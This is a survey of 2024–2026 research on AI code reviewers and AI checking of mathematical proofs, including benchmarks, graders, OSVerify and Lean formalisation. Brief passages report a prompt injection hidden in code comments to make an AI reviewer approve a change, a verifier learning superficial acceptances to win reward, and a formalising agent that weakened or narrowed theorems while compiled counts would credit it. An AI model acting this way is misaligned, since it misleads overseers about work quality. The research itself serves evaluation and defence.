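In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company is probably the one Newman and colleagues describe. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's internal records to track 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests before and after that change in policy, from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose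 from 21.2 to 44.3.

Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

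People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the total grew even faster. The share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Much of the remaining human review also became lighter. Each reviewer commented on about as many pull requests a month as before, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

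The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, and so did the rate of follow-up fixes. This is some of the best evidence that a company can cut back human review without an obvious loss of quality. But with three times as many changes, a flat rate still means about three times as many reverts. Reverts also reflect only the problems that somebody notices fairly soon, and code that works but is hard to maintain could take years to cause trouble.

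He and colleagues could estimate the effect of AI on output by comparing developers who started using it at different times, but this method didn't work for AI review, which reached everyone at about the same time. Developers might have reverted fewer changes if people had kept reviewing as before, or the better coding models of early 2026 might have offset a loss from weaker review. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may find the change harder.

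### How benchmarks are built and why rankings change

Companies can test an AI reviewer on live work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite one example, Atlassian's large-scale online evaluation of its RovoDev reviewer. A benchmark is cheaper and easier for others to repeat, but it needs a list of the faults in each pull request, and each way of making that list has its own bias.

To test an AI reviewer, researchers can insert bugs into working code, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT. They then know where each bug is, but inserted bugs tend to be small and familiar. They can also collect pull requests that fixed real bugs and treat the changed lines as the location of the fault. These bugs are realistic, but developers often tidy other code in the same change, so some of the changed lines may never have been wrong. A third method is to have people write the comments that a good review should contain, then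 use a model to judge whether the AI reviewer made the same points. The AI reviewer's wording doesn't have to match, but the human-written comments leave out whatever those people missed.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, used all three methods. They tested five models on 100 inserted bugs and 50 real fixes, then ran two of the models on an outside benchmark from Martian AI, which has 50 pull requests and 136 human-curated comments. Their main result was that Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model that cost about three times as much per review. Most of their scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low:

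| Measure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| F1, inserted bugs | 0.847 | 0.796 |
| F1, real fixes | 0.066 | 0.050 |
| F1, both sets together | 0.365 | 0.343 |
| Precision, both sets | 48.6% | 55.8% |
| Recall, both sets | 29.3% | 24.8% |
| F1 weighted by severity, both sets | 0.485 | 0.543 |
| F1, Martian benchmark | 0.364 | 0.271 |

Haiku's advantage comes from commenting more. On the Martian benchmark, 56 of its 172 comments matched the list, compared with 30 of Sonnet's 85. Haiku therefore found 26 more faults but raised 61 more false alarms, so only about 30% of the additional comments were right. With the illustrative figures used earlier for OpenAI's formula, a comment with a 30% chance of being right is worth posting if it could save an hour of repairs, but not if it could save only ten minutes.

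F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A common variant, F0.5, gives more weight to precision, which OpenAI's designers also chose to favor. Sonnet's F0.5 on the combined set, calculated from the precision and recall in the table, is 0.446, compared with 0.429 for the smaller model. Sonnet also scores higher when serious faults count for more. So the smaller model was better for a team that wants to catch as many listed faults as possible, but Sonnet may have been better for a team that ignores tools with too many false alarms.

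Changing the source of the bugs made an even bigger difference. Minimax M2.7, a Chinese model, came first in a trial with 25 inserted bugs and last on the real fixes, where its F1 was 0.007. Kumar and colleagues conclude that tests with inserted bugs greatly overstate what AI reviewers can do. They are probably right that inserted bugs are too easy, but much of the drop in scores may come from their answer key, which they generated automatically from the changed lines and acknowledge may include refactoring. Haiku scored 0.364 on the Martian pull requests, which are also real but have an answer key that people checked.

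The study has a commercial connection. Raj works at VibeOps Research, the work was part of the VibeOps project, and VibeOps offers automated code review. All five models ran with VibeOps's production prompt, so the results may partly show which model suits that prompt. The researchers also say that pooling the findings of two models lowered recall from 29.3% to 22.6% or less. This can't be right as reported, because a pool that includes everything Haiku found must contain at least as many of the listed faults as Haiku found alone. Their advice against combining models therefore has little support.

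Benchmarks of any kind may also leave out part of a reviewer's job. According to Khan and colleagues, 16 of 60 older datasets separately tested whether a system understood a change, for example by having it identify which other code the change affects, but only one of the 31 newer datasets does. Catching faults like the renamed notification in Srikanth's example requires this skill.

### Whether people should still review every change

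In June 2026 Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argued in *The End of Code Review* that human review of routine changes should no longer be mandatory. He contends that AI agents can now find defects, enforce style, pass on knowledge and keep a team informed at lower cost than people can. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and earlier research at Microsoft had concluded that review mostly didn't find deep bugs.

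Monperrus considers having people review AI-written code a dead end. The volume overwhelms the reviewers, who start to approve anything that looks plausible and passes its tests. The company that He and colleagues studied fits this description fairly well. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code, and let agents approve the rest.

This position paper presents no new data, and its evidence that agents are ready is weaker than its case against hurried human review. It relies heavily on how many software problems agents can fix, but fixing a reported problem is a different skill from noticing one that nobody has reported. It also cites CodeReviewer, the 2022 model that imitated human comments, as evidence that AI comments can match human ones.

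Monperrus recognizes that an AI reviewer may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the code, and suggests requiring several independent agents to agree. This would help only if the agents made different mistakes. In Kumar's experiment, all five models, from four companies, found nothing in 19 of the 150 samples. Monperrus also warns that an attacker could hide instructions in a code comment to make the AI reviewer approve the change, and that no complete defense exists.

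Another objection is that review spreads knowledge of the code. A developer who has reviewed a change may be able to repair it when its author is away. In the 300 open-source projects, Zhong and colleagues found that 31% of human comments on human-written code were questions about what the change did or why. Another 4% to 6% shared knowledge such as project conventions. More than 95% of AI comments dealt only with defects and improvements.

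Monperrus replies that an agent can write an explanation of every change. He concedes that teams would lose informal conversations, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace them. I find the objection convincing for reviews in which somebody reads and discusses the code, but weak for approvals without comment, which may teach the reviewer very little. A team could have AI check every change for bugs and ask people to review a smaller number properly, chosen partly for what they would learn.

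Practitioners disagree about this as well. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help analyze 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads, and concluded that the effect of AI on software depends largely on a team's expertise and how it organizes review. Their theory is based on what people write online, where early adopters and vendors are overrepresented.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Most of the conditions respondents set for reviewing AI-written code concerned the person submitting it. They wanted someone to explain the change, keep it small, test it beyond the automated checks, answer questions and maintain it after it was merged. When nobody had done this, the work fell to the reviewer, and some respondents said this changed how they mentored contributors. Reviewers may be less demanding in practice than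 in their questionnaire answers. But the answers suggest why a tool that finds more bugs may not relieve an overworked maintainer, who still has to work out what a change is for and whether anyone will maintain it.

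## 2025 to 2026: AI checking of proofs written in ordinary language

Researchers test proof verifiers mainly by comparing their verdicts with those of mathematicians, because a faulty proof can go unnoticed for years, whereas a faulty change to a program often breaks something and a developer has to undo it. This testing began with olympiad problems, because contests already have marking schemes and people who know how to apply them.

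### Grading contest proofs

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests of AI grading whose results seem to conflict. In the first, experts marked AI-written proofs from 0 to 7, the scale used at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and an AI grader called ProofAutoGrader marked the same proofs. ProofAutoGrader is Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with the problem, the proof, a correct solution and marking guidelines. The correlation between the average marks that 14 models received from the experts and from ProofAutoGrader was 0.96 on 30 easier problems and 0.93 on 30 harder ones, where 1 would mean that one average predicts the other perfectly. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

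The second test, IMO-GradingBench, has 1,000 proofs that an evaluator must sort into four classes: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). The classes are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 54% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had done very well as ProofAutoGrader, was right 44% of the time.

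Averaging explains much of the difference. If a grader's marks are typically off by two points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, most of these errors cancel over 30 problems, and the average is off by about 0.4 points (2/√30). The experts' averages on the harder problems ran from 0.2 points for the weakest model to 4.6 for the strongest, so this grader would still reach a correlation of about 0.95. A constant bias doesn't lower the correlation either, so a grader that gave every model one point too many would have a perfect correlation.

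ProofAutoGrader also had a correct solution and guidelines to work from, while the models in the second test had only the problem and the proof. The 54% is a harsh score because confusing a 7 with a 6 counts as much as confusing a 7 with a 0. Luong and colleagues consider ProofAutoGrader good enough for comparing models, but want people to confirm the marks of individual proofs. The grader sometimes missed large logical errors, and it marked down correct solutions that took an unusual route.

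### Cheap graders and strict rules

Grading thousands of proofs with a leading model is expensive. In August, Grayzel (2026) tested in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* whether cheap open models could instead mark each proof as a pass or a fail, with 6 points as the pass mark. Every judge was given a correct solution to the problem. On a sample of 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human verdict 87.5% of the time, at $0.0016 per proof. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time and cost about a hundred times as much, at $0.162 per proof. Most of the proofs were fails, so a judge that failed every one would have agreed 71.5% of the time. The sample was also too small to rank the judges, and on all 1,000 proofs another cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, overtook GPT-OSS-120B.

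Grayzel then combined three cheap judges. Converted into this field's usual error rates, the results on the full benchmark were:

| Rule for accepting a proof | TNR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three judges pass it | 84% | 9% |
| All three judges pass it | 93% | 22% |

Even under the strict rule, human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. A third of the proofs in this benchmark were good enough to pass. If only 1% were, the same error rates would make about nine in ten of the accepted proofs wrong.

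Giving the judge a correct solution probably matters even more. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges worked without a correct solution and were about 10% less accurate than leading models. Open problems have no known solution to give the judge, and Grayzel doesn't claim that the results carry over to them.

In October, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models on errors that people had planted. They took correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and damaged them in ways that should cost a known number of points, for instance by applying a lemma without justifying it. This gave 48 solutions. They also built a grader, MABGrader, on the idea that a model finds it easier to assess a proposed mark than to come up with one. For each mark *g* from 0 to 7, a model writes a justification.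 The same model then rates how fair the justifications are, one per round, and chooses which to rate next by looking for the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_g$ is the mark's average rating so far on a scale from 0 to 1, *N*<sub>*g*</sub> is how often the model has rated it, *t* is the round, and *c* is a constant the team set to 0.25. The second term shrinks as a mark is rated more often. MABGrader therefore spends its computing on marks with high average ratings or few ratings, and little on marks that are plainly wrong. MABGrader beat an earlier grader by 26% on a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

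### How far human graders agree

None of the 20 models matched the human marks as closely as the two human annotators matched each other. The annotators gave the same mark in only 58% of cases and were within one point of each other in 85%.

Graders agree at similar rates in research mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians marked AI answers to research-level questions from 0 to 3. In a small check with several graders per answer, two graders gave the same mark 56% of the time and were within one point 90% of the time. The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people choosing among four marks at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time. With the eight marks used in an olympiad, they would be within one point 34% of the time.

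For pass/fail grading of contest proofs, Ospanov and colleagues cite a human agreement rate of about 90%. Grayzel's best AI judges come close, at 87% to 88% on the full benchmark. This doesn't show that they check proofs almost as well as people do, because the two figures come from different sets of proofs and the AI judges were given the answer. Human graders may also agree completely about where a proof goes wrong but disagree about whether it deserves five points or six.

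### Flawed proofs that look right

VerifierBench, the verification half of *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026), tests whether AI systems can judge proofs without being given a correct solution. It has 888 AI-written proofs for problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. To find plausible proofs, the researchers ran a smaller verifier several times on each candidate and kept those that got mixed verdicts. Experts with doctoral-level training then read every proof to the end, whereas the labelers for Lightman and colleagues had stopped at the first mistake. The experts kept reading because AI-written proofs often contain a harmless slip before the error that matters. They separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones such as a slip in notation.

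An evaluator had to give a verdict and explain it. The last column counts a rejection only if the explanation also matched the experts' analysis:

| Model | FNR | TNR, verdict only | TNR, verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 49% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5% | 39% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 38% | 35% |

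Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the flawed proofs. Some of the spread between models comes from strictness, since the models that rejected the fewest valid proofs also caught the fewest flawed ones. But strictness can't explain the result for GPT-5.5, which accepted a quarter of the flawed proofs and rejected a fifth of the valid ones. The bottom half of the table also gives reason for caution about Grayzel's result, in which GPT-OSS-120B matched leading models when it had a correct solution to compare with. Here, without one, it accepted 61% of the flawed proofs. The missing solution is probably only part of the reason, because the proofs in VerifierBench are harder and the researchers chose them to be confusing.

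The true negative rate (TNR) fell by 12 points on average across 11 models when a rejection counted only if the model gave the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* tests critiques of programs for the same weakness, rejecting flawed work for the wrong reason, and DeepSeekMath-V2 used a meta-verifier to try to train it away.

Models that were good at writing proofs weren't always good at checking them. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second of the 11 models at writing undergraduate proofs but last at rejecting flawed ones. The writing ranking is uncertain because an automatic verifier scored the proofs, but the gap between the two rankings is large.

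### Training data without an expert for every proof

To learn to reject plausible but wrong proofs, a verifier needs many reliably labeled examples. Textbooks contain many correct proofs but almost no realistic wrong ones. Most of the proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*'s roughly 2,000 expert annotations contained errors, so a verifier trained on them might have learned to reject everything. The researchers had models repair some of the flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, which added about 1,200 valid examples.

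*ProofVerifier* replaces most of the expert labeling with agreement among models. Its developers at Peking University collected problems from several contests and had four models write proofs in several ways. One way was to have a model fill in key steps blanked out of a correct proof, which produced subtle errors much like a person's. Three models then gave five judgments of each proof, and the team kept a proof only if all five agreed.

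People checked the models' labels in batches. Each batch held proofs from one source, one method and one generator, because the team assumed that such proofs share the same weaknesses. People read a sample of each batch in three rounds, and the sample grew to at most about 2.5% of the batch. The team discarded the whole batch if the models' labels matched the human labels in less than 75% of cases in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third. Of 30 batches, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. This process produced 20,904 labeled proofs with less than 100 hours of human work. Checking every proof by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours.

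A drawback of requiring unanimity is that it removes the proofs that are difficult for models. As with DeepSeek's automatic labels, a flawed proof is labeled "valid" if every judgment misses the flaw. The audit will catch such errors only if they are frequent within a batch. The roughly 6% of labels that people disputed may well be concentrated in the subtle cases that a verifier most needs to learn.

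Training on these labels nevertheless raised the accuracy of the largest ProofVerifier model, with 32 billion parameters, from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs that people had labeled. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the models that had labeled its training data, scored about 75%.

The developers also found one way that training can make a verifier too lenient. Early in training, their model wrote short acceptances and long rejections, because a rejection had to explain a fault. A common training method gives every response the same total weight, so each word of a short response counts for more. Under this method, the model learned to produce quick, superficial acceptances. Giving every word equal weight made it ramble instead. They settled on a blend of the two weightings and had another model cancel the reward for any analysis that repeated itself or lapsed into nonsense.

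### Labels from a proof assistant

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) trains a verifier on labels from the proof assistant Lean, with no human labeling. A model proves a theorem in numbered steps and writes each step twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean. It gets no feedback from Lean while writing, because the team wants to keep its mistakes and feedback would let it fix them. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. Steps before the first failure are labeled "correct", and the failing step and all later ones are labeled "incorrect". A second model reads Lean's error message and discards proofs that failed only because of how the first model wrote the Lean code. The verifier trains on the ordinary-language steps alone.

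In one of the team's examples, the fifth of six steps claims without justification that a certain operation leaves an element *x* unchanged. Lean rejects the step, so steps 1 to 4 count as correct and steps 5 and 6 as incorrect. For a flawed proof like this one, the verifier's reward during training is

$$0.7 \times R_c R_i + 0.3 \times V$$

where *R*<sub>*c*</sub> is the share of correct steps that it labels correct, *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and *V* is 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 if not. A verifier that flags only step 6 gets 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.65. One that approves every step gets nothing, because *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is then 0 and so is *V*. Multiplying the two shares prevents a verifier from earning most of the reward by giving every step the same label.

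The method produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps. The team trained two copies of a small model for equally long, one on these labels and one on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (the team's own) | 60.3% | 74.7% |
| Hard2Verify | 63.1% | 72.8% |
| IMO-GradingBench (correct or not) | 57.0% | 66.4% |
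| PRMBench | 43.3% | 47.4% |
| ProcessBench | 83.0% | 74.9% |

The first row is weak evidence because that test's labels come from the same process as the training data. The gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are more convincing because those benchmarks have human labels. The loss on ProcessBench may reflect a difference in standards. ProcessBench doesn't count a missing justification as an error if the argument holds without it, while Lean requires every step to be justified.

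Many of the labels are also wrong. The team had Claude Opus 5 examine flagged steps without telling it their labels. In each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be correct and justified. In most of these cases, only the Lean version had failed. A verifier trained on such labels may learn to reject sound steps. By contrast, Claude disputed only 1 of 52 proofs that Lean had accepted.

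The team tested larger models for comparison, and the best of them, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 85.4% on IMO-GradingBench without special training or a reference solution. This score is the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect proofs, so it isn't comparable with o3's 54% across four classes. Small trained verifiers are still well behind the best general models but cost far less to run.

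### OSVerify: separating suspicion from judgment

In OSVerify, also from October 2026, Nie and colleagues changed how a verifier works through a proof and left the underlying model alone. The method has four stages:

1. **Split.** A model divides the solution in two at a natural boundary and then divides each half again. Together with the full text, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. **Propose.** For each piece, the model lists possible errors and explains how each might invalidate the proof. It has the whole solution available, so it doesn't object to a symbol merely because an earlier piece defined it.
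3. **Test.** A second step, the validator, takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each suspicion.
4. **Decide.** The score of a suspicion is the share of tests that found it substantial. The score of the solution is the highest score among its suspicions, and OSVerify rejects the solution if this reaches a set threshold.

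For example, a proof might raise three suspicions: an undefined symbol, a missing case, and a division by something that could be zero. The validator rates them as substantial in 0, 3 and 14 of 16 tests, respectively. The proof's score is the highest of these, 14/16, or 88%, so with a threshold of 60% OSVerify rejects it. Averaging the three would give 35% and let the proof through, even though one fatal error makes a proof invalid.

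Because OSVerify takes the highest score, its validator must rarely pass false suspicions. If a valid proof attracts 20 false suspicions and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, OSVerify will reject the proof about 18% of the time. To keep the FNR at 5%, each suspicion's chance of passing would have to fall to about 0.25%.

Nie and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b on research-level problems to test their assumption that errors are easier to confirm than to find. When the model scored whole solutions, it gave an invalid one a higher rejection score than a valid one 68% of the time. When it scored specific suspected errors, it gave a substantial error a higher score than a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time.

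They then compared OSVerify with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and the share of rejections is the score. For both methods they looked for the threshold with the highest TNR that kept the FNR at or below 5%:

| Test set | Invalid / valid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (undergraduate contest) | 58 / 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
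| Hard2Verify | 163 / 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 59 / 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

OSVerify also did better than voting when both were allowed the same number of tokens, so the gain doesn't come only from using more computation. Adding more votes helped only up to a point, as it had with DeepSeek-GRM.

The team chose weak models because the newest ones might solve these problems themselves, whereas a verifier for open problems has to judge work it couldn't have produced. This choice makes the comparison with voting more informative, but it leaves open how much the method adds to a strong model. With the somewhat stronger GPT-5-mini, OSVerify's lead shrank to about three points on Hard2Verify but stayed above 17 points on the research problems.

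The 5% limit may not hold on new proofs. The team chose each threshold on the same solutions it used for the test, which makes both methods look better than they should. With only 35 valid research solutions, an FNR of at most 5% allows only one wrongful rejection, and the true rate could easily be higher. Even if the 58% figure is accurate, it is modest. By the workload formula, if 1% of the candidates were valid, an expert would still read about 45 for each valid one kept, compared with 68 under voting.

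### Mistakes in research papers

To check real research, Nie and colleagues switched to the strongest models available. They ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field, and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. The main conclusions of all eleven papers still held after revision.

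This is good evidence that OSVerify finds real errors in difficult work. It isn't much evidence about precision or recall, because Nie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms came with the eleven mistakes or how many other mistakes the system missed. The outcome also makes "valid" harder to define. A referee would send back a paper with a nontrivial mistake, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true would consider that rejection wrong if the theorem holds.

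*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu 2026) describes two cases in which ordinary AI checks had found no errors. Liu, a Stanford mathematician, helped build OSVerify. In the first case, another mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a conjecture that Kamnitzer posed in 2022, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error that Codex had missed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify found a second error that again invalidated the proof.

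The second case is the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years. The conjecture is that a certain whole number attached to elliptic curves of a particular kind is always 1, and it matters for the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Liu and two colleagues wrote a proof with AI help. They ran twelve separate checks on an early draft with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Neither these checks nor human readers found an error, but OSVerify, running the older GPT-5.6 Sol, reported a mistake and suggested fixes for the three places it affected.

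All twelve checks missed the mistake. If each had an independent 30% chance of finding it, all twelve would miss it only about 1% of the time. So either each check had a much smaller chance than that, or the checks tended to miss the same mistakes. Either way, a thirteenth check of the same kind would have added little. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician in Paris, describes giving a promising argument to two or three models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading the argument critically. The models' objections often save time, but Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as settling whether the argument is correct.

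The Manin case doesn't establish that OSVerify is better than the models it outperformed. OSVerify's developers picked the example, and nobody has published a list of errors that OSVerify missed and a plain model caught. Liu estimates that an OSVerify run on a paper takes one to five hours, so OSVerify may also have used far more computing than any single check by the other models. A fair trial would plant errors in a set of research papers and give each method the same amount of computing.

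OSVerify has also worked inside a system that searches for proofs, where it rejects failed attempts until one passes. Nie and colleagues report that the combined system proved three conjectures in the Langlands program, a web of links between number theory and geometry, and that experts confirmed the proofs. Such systems need a strict verifier because, as Liu explains, agents that share a store of proven facts will build on any false lemma that gets in, and the errors accumulate until the run is useless.

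### The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics

OpenAI could have run a check like OSVerify before posting its preprints, but the checking fell to outsiders. Henry Cohn complains about this kind of situation in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), a guest post published on September 15 on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. "Technical debt" is a programmer's term for the work that a quick solution leaves for somebody to do later. In Nie and colleagues' summary, Cohn warns that anyone who releases AI solutions without verifying them irresponsibly pushes a great deal of work onto other mathematicians.

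Verification would solve only part of this problem. Cohn argues that current models solve problems much better than they explain the solutions, and that they often produce "math slop", full of elaborate calculations and needless complications. It may be correct and even contain important new ideas, but reading it carefully is miserable, and the mathematician who cleans it up gets less credit than whoever announced the result. Cohn's example of a proof that nobody can use is one written by a person, Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. It has had little impact because other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it, and Cohn thinks this would be true even if the proof were valid.

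Mathematicians often apply theorems without reading the proofs, so one could argue that a theorem is useful once people know it is true. Cohn's reply is that people who lack understanding usually don't know which question to ask, so an isolated answer is seldom the one they need. His reply is persuasive for problems like the one he worked on for years and Maryna Viazovska solved, where the method opened up lines of research for others. It is weaker for a lemma that somebody needs to finish a larger argument, where a reliable verdict may be enough.

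Tao shares some of these concerns. Four days before Cohn's post, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that language models can now solve major outstanding problems, but object to how AI companies are going about it. Tao is more interested than Cohn, though, in building something new for machine-made proofs. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao compares making AI write publishable papers to refitting cars for streets designed for pedestrians. Tao would rather have separate libraries where machines deposit rough proofs and people turn the interesting ones into good ones. Those libraries would need a verifier to check proofs before they are added, so that nobody spends a month polishing one that turns out to be wrong.

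## 2026: AI and formal proof checking

Libraries of machine-written proofs like the ones Tao proposes would be easiest to run if the proofs were formal, because a proof assistant could check each one before it was admitted. AI systems now write very long formal proofs. According to Liu, OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge, working with Claude, announced in November reportedly has about 17 million. Nobody will read a proof that long, so people have to rely on the program that checks it and on the much shorter part that states the theorem.

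### What a kernel checks

Most of a proof assistant helps people and AI systems write proofs. This part can use any method to find a step, including guesswork. Lean then passes a complete record of the argument to its kernel, which checks that each step's premises are already established and that a rule of logic leads from them to the conclusion.

Suppose a proof concludes that 7 is odd because every prime above 2 is odd. The kernel looks for a proof of the general theorem, a proof that 7 is prime and a proof that 7 is greater than 2. It then confirms that applying the theorem to 7 gives exactly the stated conclusion. It rejects the proof if anything is missing or doesn't fit.

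A kernel checks the steps of a proof rather than finding them, so it needs no search or mathematical insight and can be small enough for specialists to examine closely. Its verdict also doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the part of Lean that prepares proofs for the kernel is untrusted by design, so the kernel has to reject a bad proof on its own. Leonardo de Moura created Lean and is chief architect of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops it.

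A sound kernel's verdicts therefore remain reliable even when a generator is trained to win its approval, unlike those of learned evaluators. This reliability also makes the kernel a useful source of training labels, such as the ones LeanPRM uses. But the kernel checks only whether a proof is valid. People still have to check whether the formal statement has the intended meaning and whether the kernel itself has faults.

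Running the check can also be hard when a proof is very long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the attempt succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

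### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is also a good example of how a translation can go wrong. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that amounts to this:

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

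Lean accepts this as well-formed. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the translation omits the hypothesis that *a*, *b* and *c* are positive. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. An AI system asked to prove or refute it could return a one-line refutation that the kernel would correctly accept, but that has no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

A dropped hypothesis can be harmless. It makes a claim about all numbers stronger, so a proof of the stronger claim also proves the original. An added hypothesis is more dangerous when a system is trying to prove a theorem, because it makes the claim weaker and usually easier to prove.

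In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations. The agent produced complete Lean proofs for 84 of the book's 175 statements. Several statements didn't match the book, though a count of compiled statements would include them. For a theorem about square matrices of every size *n*, the agent proved only the cases *n* = 1 to 7, as seven separate theorems. It added hypotheses to other theorems and translated only parts of some definitions.

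According to Xena, 290 of the results that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. A reader can find such a mismatch by comparing the code with the paper, without examining the proof.

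Comparing the two is much harder when the statement relies on long definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If a definition described the wrong group, the right group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. This argument wouldn't catch a definition that lets in extra groups, because that makes the theorem easier to prove. It also doesn't help with an open problem such as the Hodge conjecture. A proposed Lean statement of that conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines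 beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library.

### Measuring faithfulness

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how often statements translated into Lean compile but have the wrong meaning. AI systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks, without proving them. If a translation compiled, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded its faithfulness to the original from 0 to 10. The team accepted the translation if both gave it at least 9.

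| System | Compiled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with error messages, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the last two systems. Dropping Gemini as a judge would have changed the verdict on at most three statements for each earlier system.

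The team compared the judges' verdicts with human reviews in three ways. An expert reviewed a random sample of the agent's accepted translations and found 67 of 70 faithful. Three reviewers, who did not see the judges' grades, read all 67 of the agent's translations that had compiled but failed. A majority considered 54 of them wrong and 13 faithful. On a separate sample of translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, the judges' verdict matched the human majority in 54 of 59 cases.

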